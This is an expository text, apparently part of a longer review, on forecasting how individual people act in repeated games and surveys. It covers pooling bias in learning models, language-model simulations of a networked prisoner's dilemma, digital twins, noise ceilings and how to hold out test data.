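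Other objections concern Centaur as a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it can't lead to such a theory because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A forecaster can accept both points and still use Centaur's predictions of choices.

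### Players that the training can ignore

Training minimises the average loss, which weights each type by its share of the data. A network can therefore do well overall while predicting a rare type very badly.

Consider a population in which 98% of players repeat their last move 90% of the time, and the other 2% switch 90% of the time. A network that treats everyone alike does best by giving repetition a probability of 88.4%. Its log loss per move compares with that of a forecaster who knows each player's type as follows:

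| | Players who usually repeat | Players who usually switch | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 0.326 | 1.951 | 0.359 |
| Knows each player's type | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

For the switchers, the network's forecasts are almost three times as bad as tossing a coin. Yet learning to recognise them would reduce the average loss by only 0.034 per move. With enough data, capacity and training, the network would still learn to recognise them, because even a small reduction counts. In practice, it may learn other things first or have too few examples. A type with a 2% share would have about 17 members among Kolumbus and Noti's 864 players, and only seven or eight in an experiment of average size in Centaur's data.

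Anyone who has to deal with a switcher gets much worse predictions if the forecaster ignores the type. If a forecaster starts by giving the switchers a probability of 2%, the guarantee for mixtures of types limits its total extra loss from not knowing the type to ln 50 ≈ 3.9, however long the record. The network that treats everyone alike has an extra loss of 1.63 on every move, so its total exceeds 3.9 on the third move.

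One remedy is to give rare players more weight in training. But if switchers made up half the training sample, the network would start by giving every new player an even chance of switching, which would raise the loss on its first forecast for an ordinary player from 0.326 to 0.693. The forecaster would have to correct for the altered shares and would also have to know who the rare players were. Giving more weight to whoever the network predicts worst removes the need to identify rare players, but it also favours players who choose at random, whom no network could predict.

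Another option is to add simulated players with unusual policies to the training data. This helps only with policies that somebody has thought of, so the forecaster again depends on a list of types. Binz and colleagues would like to include participants' age, personality and other characteristics in future data, so that a model could learn how these relate to behaviour. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes recent versions of Centaur as able to simulate a specified kind of person, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, but adds that researchers must keep checking any such simulator against new human data. If a player's record is long enough, the forecaster can also fine-tune a copy of the network on it, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues did for chess players.

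A simpler safeguard is to combine the network with a forecaster that learns only from the current player's moves, for example by counting how often the player switches. Suppose the network starts with 95% of the weight and the simple forecaster with 5%, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after each move. Over the whole record, the combination's total loss is at most 0.05 higher than the network's if the network predicts that player better, and at most 3.0 higher than the simple forecaster's if the simple forecaster does.

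## Whether a good fit to the average shows how the players decide

A predictor that treats all players alike can forecast fairly well and still be wrong about how any of them decides. Suppose half the players in a game choose Left 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, with each move independent of the last. Both kinds of player repeat their previous move 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A researcher who pools the records would see Left and Right chosen equally often and expect independent moves to repeat only 50% of the time. The extra 18 percentage points look like habit or reinforcement learning, even though no player's past moves affect their next one.

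Longer histories make the mistake more convincing. In the pooled data, players choose Left 68% of the time after one Left, 76% after two in a row and 79% after three. The rate rises only because each Left makes it more likely that the player is one of those who favour Left, but it looks as if each choice strengthened a habit.

Examining each player's record separately reveals the mistake. A player who favours Left chooses it 80% of the time whether their previous move was Left or Right. However, this check is also biased when records are short. In a record of n independent moves, the correlation between successive moves, measured around the player's own average, is −1/n on average. With ten moves that is −0.1, so players with no memory would seem to alternate slightly.

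### Why pooling favours reinforcement learning

*Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that pooled estimation can cause the same mistake when researchers compare learning models. If players' parameters differ, fitting one set to everybody can severely bias the comparison towards reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid them well, and against belief learning, in which they respond to a forecast of their opponents' moves. The bias affects both comparisons of the two models' fit and estimates of each one's weight in a combined model such as EWA.

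The EWA formula shows where the bias comes from. A player's own past choices enter it only through the term (1 − δ)I, which is zero for a belief learner, whose δ is 1. A pooled belief learning model therefore makes the same forecast for everyone who has seen the same moves by opponents. But a player's own past choices are evidence about that player's hidden parameters, just as choosing Left is evidence of a lasting preference for Left. This evidence can affect the pooled model's forecasts only if δ is below 1, so the estimate of δ falls and the players appear to be reinforcement learners.

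The effect can be very large. Suppose that Left and Right both give one point every time in the example above. A belief learner would have no reason to prefer either one, so the pooled belief model forecasts 50% for each and has a log loss of 0.693 per move. A reinforcement learner who remembers only the last round, with λ at 0.754, would repeat the last move 68% of the time, and this model has a log loss of 0.627 per move. With 100 players making 50 moves each, the data would wrongly favour reinforcement by a factor of about 10¹⁴¹, and a larger experiment would increase that factor.

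Players who do respond to beliefs can cause the same confusion. Suppose everyone knows that action A pays one point more than action B, but half the players have a λ of 2.20 and the other half a λ of 0.41. The first half will choose A 90% of the time, and the second half 60%. In the pooled data, players choose A 78% of the time after choosing A, but only 66% of the time after choosing B. This happens because a player who chose A is probably one of the more careful ones, but it looks as if choosing A made A more attractive.

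As a remedy, Wilcox recommends a random-parameter model. The researcher assumes that parameters vary across players according to some distribution, and estimates that distribution instead of a single set of values. The model averages the probability of each player's whole record over the possible parameter values. In the Left and Right example, differences between players would account for the repetition in this model, and adding reinforcement would not improve the fit.

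Fitting each player separately also avoids pooling, but it needs far longer records than most experiments provide. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, simulated 14 players with known EWA parameters in two simple games and tried to recover the parameters from each player's moves. With 30 rounds, the estimates were badly off. For one player whose true λ was 0.5, the average estimate was 0.89. In one of the games, the fitting procedure failed to converge in 65 to 131 of the 200 runs, depending on the player. Estimates from 50 or 100 rounds were not much better, and they began to look reasonable only at around 500. Short records often contain so little variation that many combinations of parameters fit them equally well.

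Cabrales and García-Fontes then let one parameter vary across players and estimated its distribution from ten simulated experiments of 30 rounds each. The average estimates were now almost exactly right, but the estimated shape of the distribution still varied a good deal from run to run. They had assumed the correct kind of distribution, and they warned that even a slightly wrong one could cause serious bias. But Wilcox later found that random-parameter models can greatly reduce the bias even when the researcher specifies them incorrectly.

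Correcting the bias doesn't always change which model describes players better. In the rock-paper-scissors data that *Application* reanalysed, letting parameters vary between players raised the estimated weight on missed payoffs only slightly. For most participants, the plausible values were all close to zero, so reinforcement learning remained the better description. Wilcox's result is therefore a reason to distrust pooled comparisons, but it doesn't show that people are belief learners.

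### Nine language models in a human experiment

Simulations with language models raise the same problem. A model can come close to the average level of human cooperation, as Llama 3.1 did in the festival games, even if its simulated players don't decide as people do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues looked for this mismatch in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), using data from a large human experiment published in 2012.

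The participants in that experiment played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all of their neighbours or to defect against all of them. They earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if they defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Both networks also had a control version in which players' neighbours changed every round.

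Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced the players with language models and kept the same networks and number of rounds. They called the two options green and brown so that a model would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They also told the models that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected their behaviour. After the first round, each prompt listed what the model and its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round.

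The researchers first tried nine open models on the lattice, and average cooperation differed greatly between them. They used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human data. Its fit to the average on the lattice is therefore weak evidence that it resembles people, since trying nine models gives a good chance of finding one near the right average. Llama 4 did reproduce the early fall in cooperation and the levelling off that followed. Its average cooperation over time on the lattice had a correlation of 0.61 with the human average, but the correlation for changes from one round to the next was only 0.28.

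The table gives average cooperation in each condition, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates:

| | Average, people | Average, Llama 4 | Spread, people | Spread, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
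| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

Llama 4's averages are off by 4 to 9 points, and its spread is much too small in every condition except the uneven network with fixed neighbours. The set-up may be partly responsible. All the agents on the lattice ran on the same model, with the same instructions and the same number of neighbours, so little besides their neighbours' behaviour could make them act differently. On the uneven network, some agents had many more neighbours than others, which gave them a lasting reason to behave differently. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also tried giving the agents a gender or describing them as students, and varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Neither made much difference. Qwen3 32B, the second-best model, also produced too little spread.

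They then examined how each player's next move depended on their own last move and on the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. On the lattice, Llama 4's probability of cooperating typically differed from that of humans by 40 percentage points after a cooperative move and by 24 after a defection. Among agents that had just defected, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect to the one seen in humans.

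The reported averages and repetition rates make it possible to work out roughly how often players cooperated after each of their own moves. People on the lattice repeated their last move 64.0% of the time and Llama agents 57.9%. Over a long record, a player switches from cooperation to defection about as often as from defection to cooperation, and this gives:

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
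| Cooperates after cooperating | 51% | 28% |
| Cooperates after defecting | 28% | 30% |

The Llama agents' next move hardly depended on their own last one, while people were 23 points more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated. The second row also shows how an average can hide errors. After a defection, people and Llama agents cooperated about equally often overall, but they responded to their neighbours in opposite ways. The errors for agents with few cooperative neighbours must largely have cancelled out the errors for those with many.

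Not all of the 23-point difference comes from habit, for the same reason as in the Left and Right example. If each person had a fixed cooperation rate and chose independently every round, a spread of 17 points between people would still produce a difference of up to 12 points. The rest must come from something else, such as habit, responses to neighbours or the early decline in cooperation.

### Comparison with identical coin-tossers

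Some of the spread between players is due to chance. If everyone cooperates with the same probability p, independently in each of T rounds, their observed cooperation rates have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/T). With p at 36.8%, this equals the human spread of 17 points only if the game lasts about eight rounds. With p at 29.1%, it equals Llama 4's spread of 6.9 points if the game lasts about 43 rounds.

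People and models played the same number of rounds, so they can't both have been identical coin-tossers. If the game had lasted eight rounds, chance alone would have given the Llama agents a spread of 16 points, more than twice what they showed. Lasting differences between agents could only have added to their spread, so the game must have lasted roughly 43 rounds or more. Over 43 rounds, identical coin-tossers with the human average would have had a spread of 7.4 points. Habit makes individual rates vary more, but even if it caused all the extra repetition in people's choices, the spread would rise only to about 9 points. The human spread of 17 points is much larger, while Llama 4's is about what chance alone would produce.

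Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison but interpreted it differently. They generated 10,000 populations of identical coin-tossers who cooperated at the human average rate. To compare a simulated population with the human one, they sorted the players in each by cooperation rate, paired them in order and averaged the gaps. On the lattice, the average gap was 8.5 points for the coin-tossers and 8.1 points for the best simulation shown beside them, in which a fifth of the agents chose at random. Because the two figures are close, they concluded that the human differences on the lattice "can largely be explained by variation consistent with independent behavior".

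This conclusion doesn't follow, because the coin-tossers and the simulation were about equally far from people, and neither was close. If the 625 people had themselves been identical coin-tossers, the gap would have been less than one point. The comparison is therefore evidence that people differ from one another in lasting ways. Without random players added, the Llama 4 agents were further from people than the coin-tossers were in three of the four conditions, though the coin-tossers had the advantage of using the human average.

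### Adding random players

The human experiment had given some signs that a few participants played without a stable strategy, or even at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced some of the Llama agents with players who tossed a fair coin every round. These are the results on the lattice (lower is better in every column):

| Share of random players | Error in average cooperation over time | Average gap between individual rates | Error after cooperating | Error after defecting |
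|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points | 10.1 points | 39.7 points | 23.7 points |
| 20% | 10.9 points | 8.1 points | 25.5 points | 18.0 points |
| 50% | 5.7 points | 3.7 points | 9.6 points | 14.0 points |
| 60% | 4.9 points | 3.9 points | 6.0 points | 13.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 18.1 points |

They used 20% as their main example because it improved the match with round-to-round changes, but they warned against treating it as a correction that makes the model human-like. A researcher who matched only the average and the spread would choose 50 or 60% instead, and might conclude that over half of people play at random.

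A simpler explanation for the improvement is that people who had just cooperated did so again about 51% of the time, and choosing by coin flip gives nearly the same rate without resembling how people decide. This is why the error after a cooperative move is smallest when 90% of the players are random. Random players match people much less well after a defection, when people cooperated only 28% of the time. Adding random players can also widen the spread, because a population with two groups that cooperate at different rates is more varied than either group alone. But this replaces the range of human behaviour with two groups that nobody has found in the human data.

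Even the repetition rate can match people's only because opposite errors cancel out. With 30% random players in the population, players repeated their last move 64.5% of the time overall, almost the same as people. Random players repeat only half the time, so the Llama agents must have repeated about 71% of the time, more often than people do.

### Matching each person's action rates

When people respond to one another, matching how often each person takes each action, and not only the average, doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with an example in which two people choose between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds. Both choose at random in the first round, and the first person always repeats that choice in the second.

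If the second person can't see the first person's choice, they also repeat their own, and the two match in the second round half the time. Now suppose the second person can see it. A human copies the first person, so the two always match. A model of the human does the opposite, so they never match:

| | Each person's rate of choosing 1 | Matches when the choice is hidden | Matches when the choice is visible | Effect of showing the choice |
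|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% in every round | 50% | 100% | +50 points |
| Model | 50% in every round | 50% | 0% | −50 points |

The model predicts every action rate correctly, for each person, in each round and in both conditions. But someone who used it to decide whether to show people each other's choices would expect the opposite of the real effect. A forecaster could easily spot the error by recording what the second person did after seeing a 0 and after seeing a 1. The same kind of test revealed how Llama 4 responded to its neighbours.

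### When the mechanism matters

A forecaster can reply that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the forecasts are right. In the Left and Right example, 68% is the best forecast after a single move, whatever causes the repetition. Selten and Chmura likewise forecast the frequencies in their games without modelling how each player learned.

Zheng and colleagues give some support to this reply. They tested language models on 30 experiments based on classic human studies. In one test, a model predicted the direction in which a change would shift the result. In the other, it played the participants, and the researchers calculated the effect from their simulated behaviour. The best model had a net score of 0.847 for predicting the direction of effects outright and only 0.453 for reproducing them by simulation. Someone who only wants to know the direction of an effect may therefore do better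 without simulating individuals. However, the studies were well known, so the models may have remembered some of the results from their training data.

The mechanism matters once someone intervenes. Suppose an experimenter makes every player choose Left in the first round. If repetition comes from habit, 68% will choose Left again in the second. If it comes from lasting preferences, only 50% will, because the forced choice is unrelated to what a player prefers. Similarly, a shop that gives away free samples hoping to create a habit can't tell whether this will work from sales figures that show only that customers tend to buy the same brand again.

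A change in incentives can also separate models that made the same forecasts before. In the earlier example with actions A and B, players chose A 75% of the time on average when it paid one point more. A pooled model matches this exactly with a λ of 1.10. But the forecasts fail when the difference in payoffs grows:

| Extra payoff from A | Actual rate of choosing A | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
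| 1 point | 75% | 75% |
| 2 points | 84% | 90% |
| 4 points | 92% | 99% |

As the stakes rise, the careful half of the players soon make hardly any mistakes. Nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the careless half, who respond much less to the higher stakes. The pooled model includes no players this careless. When the actions differ by four points, players choose the worse one about seven times as often as the model predicts.

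Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved the general result for games with two actions. If people differ in λ, the single value that matches their average behaviour is always lower than the average of their true values (1.30 in this example). Researchers who ignore the differences will therefore underestimate how rational people are. The gap is small when the two actions have nearly equal payoffs and larger when the payoffs differ a lot, so researchers can't simply apply a value estimated in one game to another.

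A forecaster of averages still doesn't have to model every individual. *Quantal Response*, a companion paper, argues that one representative agent can accurately describe such a population in any game, provided that its responses follow a different formula from the individuals'. In the example, the right formula is the average of the two groups' response curves. A forecaster could learn it by recording the population's choices at many different payoffs, without finding out who belongs to which group. But the curve would no longer be right if the careless players left.

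New partners can change behaviour as much as new incentives can. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made 40% of the players on the lattice random, the remaining Llama agents repeated their last move about 75% of the time, compared with 58% when they played only among themselves. Their average cooperation in the original game did not predict this change. The rough match with human averages also does not show that people would react to random neighbours in the same way. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with people and replacing some of their neighbours with computers that choose at random.

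## How much of an individual's behaviour can be predicted, and how to test for it

A forecaster can predict most moves correctly while knowing almost nothing about the individual players. *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) provides an example from 24 prisoner's dilemma games of 51 rounds each, in which players could message each other before every move. In half the games, two people played each other, and in the other half, a person played a learning program called S#. Mathema and colleagues built a model of how S# chooses its moves and used it to predict the moves of all 48 players. The model was right about 89% of the time for S# and 88% of the time for people.

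Tit-for-tat, used as a forecasting rule, did nearly as well, because 24 of the 48 players repeated one action in more than 75% of rounds. When both players are that steady, predicting that each will copy the other's last move is usually right. Mathema and colleagues then scored the more varied players separately, and their model did significantly better than the fixed strategies. When they also left out players who often announced one move and made another, the model was right about 82% of the time. This is lower than 88%, but it is better evidence that the model captures something about how players choose.

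### Simple baselines

A forecast of individuals should have to beat some simple rules that need no model of the player:

| Rule | What it already captures |
|---|---|
| Predict the population's average for that situation | Incentives that affect everybody |
| Predict the agent's own past rate | Lasting preferences |
| Predict a repeat of the agent's last move | Habits and long runs of steady play |

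The rule that a player will repeat their own last move is often the hardest to beat, as it was for Kolumbus and Noti's networks. Mathema and colleagues did not include this rule among the fixed strategies they used for comparison, so their model might not have beaten it.

Rules that treat all players alike can predict most of their moves. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) tested several such rules on human moves in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Grim trigger predicted 72% of moves correctly and tit-for-tat 77%. A computer search found a version of grim trigger that allows for mistakes, which predicted 82% correctly. In effect, it predicts cooperation if both players have just cooperated, and defection otherwise. If a much more elaborate model also scored 82% on the same moves, that score would not be evidence that it could distinguish one player from another.

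### Averages that hide failures

An average score can hide failures in the same way as an average cooperation rate. Suppose a forecaster predicts 90 agents with 95% accuracy and another 10 with 20% accuracy. The overall accuracy is

(90 × 95% + 10 × 20%) / 100 = 87.5%,

which looks good, although the forecaster is usually wrong about one agent in ten. If there are only two actions, those ten agents aren't even hard to predict, since the opposite forecast would be right 80% of the time.

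A test of individual predictability should score each agent separately and report how the scores are spread. Some of the spread will be due to chance. If predictions were 87.5% accurate for every agent in the long run, the agents' scores over 20 moves would still have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A score of 75% would then be unremarkable, but chance would almost never produce a score of 20%.

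The worst scores can also show why forecasts fail. Mathema and colleagues found seven cases with accuracy below 80% and traced them to players who broke about half of their announced plans. Forecasts for these players improved slightly when the model did not use the messages.

### Subtracting the average for each situation

If people nearly always cooperate in one game and nearly always defect in another, forecasts based only on the two averages will correlate highly with people's choices. Subtracting the average for each situation from both the forecasts and the choices before comparing them removes this advantage. The comparison then measures how well the forecasts predict each person's departure from the average, so a forecast that is the same for everybody gets no credit.

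Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, did this with the answers of language models that researchers had instructed to respond as particular people. The data come from surveys and survey experiments, not repeated games, so the figures may not apply to strategic play. If person p's answer to question i is z(p, i), the average human answer is m(i) and the forecast is f(p, i), their score is the squared correlation between

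z(p, i) − m(i) and f(p, i) − m(i)

across all people and questions. It measures the share of the variance in people's deviations from the average that the forecasts explain. Ahn and colleagues also calculated how accurate the average answer would have been as a forecast for everybody:

| Data | Language model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
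|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies of people who had answered a long survey | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey with repeated questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US survey on the 2016 election | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Socrates, trained on 170 other studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the models in all four data sets, although it contains no information about the person. But Ahn and colleagues calculated it from other participants' answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. A language model can therefore still be useful when nobody has asked the question yet, but its accuracy in these data is no evidence that it can tell people apart.

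More information about a person improved the predictions slightly. In the 18 new studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variance with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. Predictions from other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%.

### Swapping forecasts between agents

Another test is to rescore each agent's forecasts against a different agent's actions. Swapping the forecasts doesn't change their average or spread, so any loss of accuracy must come from matching them to the wrong agents.

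Ahn and colleagues swapped GPT-4.1's forecasts between participants in the same study 10,000 times, and the share of variance explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. The original forecasts therefore did contain a small amount of information about individuals.

In a repeated game, one has to swap forecasts only between players who had the same last round. Otherwise, a forecaster that assumes everyone plays tit-for-tat will lose accuracy when its forecasts are swapped between players whose opponents have just moved differently, even though it treats all players alike. With the restriction, this forecaster's score won't change, but a forecaster that has learned from earlier rounds that one player retaliates and another forgives will still lose accuracy.

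### The noise ceiling

Agents vary in how they act when the same situation is repeated, and this limits how well any forecaster can score. The best possible score is called the noise ceiling. Explaining 5% of the variance would be impressive if the other 95% were random. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on predicting brain activity, describes two ways to estimate the ceiling: repeating the same stimulus, or treating differences between participants as noise. Forecasting individuals requires the first method, because the second counts the differences to be predicted as noise.

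In one of the four data sets, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Suppose each deviation from the average is the sum of a stable part s and a random part e, which is different each time and unrelated to anything the forecaster knows. The largest share of variance that a forecast can explain is then

Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e)),

which equals the correlation between people's first and second answers. Ahn and colleagues estimated it at 61.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is about 9% of this ceiling, so most of what it missed was stable. The estimate would be somewhat too high if people remembered their first answers and repeated them.

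Even a person's own earlier answer doesn't reach the ceiling, because it also contains noise. It explains 0.612² = 37% of the variance in the later answer. Combining several earlier answers to the same question would give a better forecast, because the noise would partly cancel out.

Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, and the other 54.8 came from how a person responded to particular questions. GPT-4.1-mini captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. If behaviour in games follows the same pattern, knowing how often someone cooperates overall will be less useful than knowing in which situations they cooperate.

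It also did much better on some topics than others. On ten questions about support for policies, it recovered question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers to those questions were nearly as stable. Ahn and colleagues couldn't determine whether the personal records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

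Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the records that the original researchers had used to describe each person to the language models. Ridge regression adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. Their regression explained 15.4% of the variance in the repeated survey and 9.0% in the 18 new studies, roughly two to three times as much as the language models. It had an advantage because it had learned from other participants' answers to each question. Still, the result shows that the records contained more information about individuals than the language models' forecasts reflected. Even with its advantage, the regression remained far below the ceiling.

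### The high accuracy of digital twins

Researchers and companies have reported much better results for digital twins, which are models of particular people. In *Mind the Gaps*, Dahiya (2026) describes a system built at the company Semilattice that predicts how individual merchants would answer survey questions. It scored 0.775 on a measure of individual accuracy, where 1 means every answer was exactly right.

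The measure is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a forecast of 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. This makes high scores fairly easy to get. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models different amounts of information about people and compared their answers on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies:

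| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers already scored 0.629, and adding the 500 answers to demographic details barely improved accuracy. It did raise the correlation, which Peng and colleagues calculated across people for each outcome to measure whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4% of the variance, close to the 4.4% that Ahn and colleagues found with much of the same data.

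Peng and colleagues give a simple example of how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Two people with similar demographic details rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only the demographic details predicts 3 for both, so it is off by one point each time. A model given more information predicts 3 and 5, which is still off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order.

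Twins can therefore be highly accurate but still weak at predicting individuals. The original analysis of the survey with repeated questions reported that twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own earlier answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this calculation, they got 89% for the language model and 93% for the average answer.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that this pattern arises because a model's answers are much closer than real people's answers to what one would expect from someone with a given profile. Such a model can reproduce the differences between groups while missing the differences within them.

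Some twins beat the average by a wide margin. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them. With both kinds of information, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 72.8% of their answers to a standard social survey exactly. Always predicting the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time. The twins therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer forecast and participants' consistency with themselves.

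The type of question probably explains part of the contrast. The survey asks about people's background and opinions, and the interviews were often informative about both. They directly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Park and colleagues had removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but people often gave an answer while talking about something else. Park and colleagues also used a newer model than Peng and colleagues did.

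The repeat answers are a useful comparison, but they don't set an upper limit on accuracy. If someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A twin could therefore be more accurate than a person's own earlier answers and still have room to improve.

### Better population fit, worse individual accuracy

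A forecaster can make its predictions vary as much as people do without learning who differs from whom. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers, the spread of its answers in the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Ahn and colleagues found that it had become worse at predicting individuals. The question-specific differences it recovered accounted for 1.7 percentage points of the variance, down from 4.3. For another fine-tuned model, in the repeated survey, the figure fell from 5.7 to 0.5. Both models' average answers also followed the human averages less closely than before fine-tuning.

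In the language model populations whose cooperation rates varied too little, widening the spread would not by itself make any simulated player more like its human counterpart. Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce individual accuracy, however. Park and colleagues raised an open model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other participants' answers to the same questions.

In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models more information about each person in steps, and measured individual accuracy and population fit. They used three opinion surveys and a set of Chinese social media posts about the collapse in Luckin Coffee's share price. More information usually helped at first, but in 26% of the steps they report, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Some of these changes were small and may have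 been due to chance.

The clearest example of better population fit with worse individual accuracy came from the Luckin data, where a Qwen model sorted people by their reaction to the news:

| Reaction | Actual share | Forecast with less information | Forecast with more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal to the company | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| Amused bystander | 25.3% | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| Opportunist | 26.7% | 24.9% | 26.9% |
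| Morally outraged | 12.0% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Rational evaluator | 6.0% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

With more information, the two largest errors shrank and the gap between the forecast and actual shares fell by about a fifth, but the number of people whose reaction the model predicted correctly also fell, by about 5%. This is possible because the gap depends only on how many people the model puts in each group. If the model moves someone who was an amused bystander into the loyal group, the totals can improve even though the forecast for that person gets worse.

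### Which records to hold out

Researchers usually test a forecaster on data they did not use to fit it. If they hide random rounds from the middle of each player's record, the forecaster can use later moves, which it would never have in a real game. Suppose a player repeats the previous move 90% of the time. A forecaster that knows only the previous move has a log loss of 0.325. Knowing the next move as well reduces the loss to 0.179, because when the moves on either side of a gap are the same, a different move in between is very unlikely.

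Hiding rounds also doesn't test whether the forecaster can predict a new player. The forecaster can fit a separate cooperation rate to each player in the data, but those rates don't help it predict anyone else. To test prediction of new players, researchers should hold out whole players, reveal each one's moves in order, and score the forecast made before each move. If the aim is to predict familiar players, they should hold out the last part of each player's record instead.

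In games, holding out single players may not be enough. A tit-for-tat player's record contains a copy of the partner's moves, one round late. If that record is in the training data, a flexible model could learn the partner's moves from it even though the partner is in the test set. It is safer to hold out both members of a pair, or the whole group if partners change.

Predictions in new situations need a separate test. The Socrates model in the earlier table was trained on 170 studies. One version explained 7.6% of the variance in people's deviations in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies outside its training data. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, explained 1.8% in the new studies. Someone who had tested the Socrates version only on the familiar studies would have concluded that the training had greatly improved individual prediction.

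### One move at a time or a whole sequence

All these scores can be computed from forecasts of single moves. A free-running simulation is a harder test because a small error can change every move that follows.

Suppose two players who both use grim trigger cooperate for 100 rounds. A model of them gives each a 1% chance of defecting after mutual cooperation. The action it treats as more likely is correct every time, and its log loss is only 0.01 per move. But when the model simulates both players, they are still cooperating after 100 rounds in only 13% of simulations (0.99²⁰⁰). In the rest, at least one simulated player defects where the real one would not, and cooperation ends for good.

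Namazova and colleagues found a similar contrast in an experiment on exploration. People first made four choices between two options as instructed, and then had either one or six free choices. People try the option that looks worse more often with six choices left than with one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model. But when Centaur generated its own choices, it didn't reproduce this difference, and its choices didn't improve over the six rounds as people's did. The prediction scores came from only six participants, so they are less certain than the simulation result.

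Other free-running tests have gone better, including the one in which Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture of planners and repeaters as people. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Binz and colleagues, reports that test and two others. Evidently, a model that simulates people well in some tasks won't necessarily do so in others.

If a player's choices are partly random, we can't expect a simulation to match them move for move. Researchers can instead give the model the first half of a player's record, have it simulate the second half many times, and check whether the player's actual cooperation rate, longest run and response to defection fall within the simulated range. Comparing these results with simulations that start from another player's record would show whether the model had captured anything specific to that player.

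### Estimating a ceiling for strategic play

To estimate a noise ceiling in a game, researchers have to observe the same person in the same situation at least twice. If a player cooperates with probability p in that situation, two independent choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The lowest expected squared error of any forecast is p(1 − p), which is half that probability. Suppose people change their choice 20% of the time when a situation is repeated, and cooperate half the time overall. No forecaster could then have a mean squared error below 0.10. Since the total variance is 0.25, a forecaster could explain at most 60% of it.

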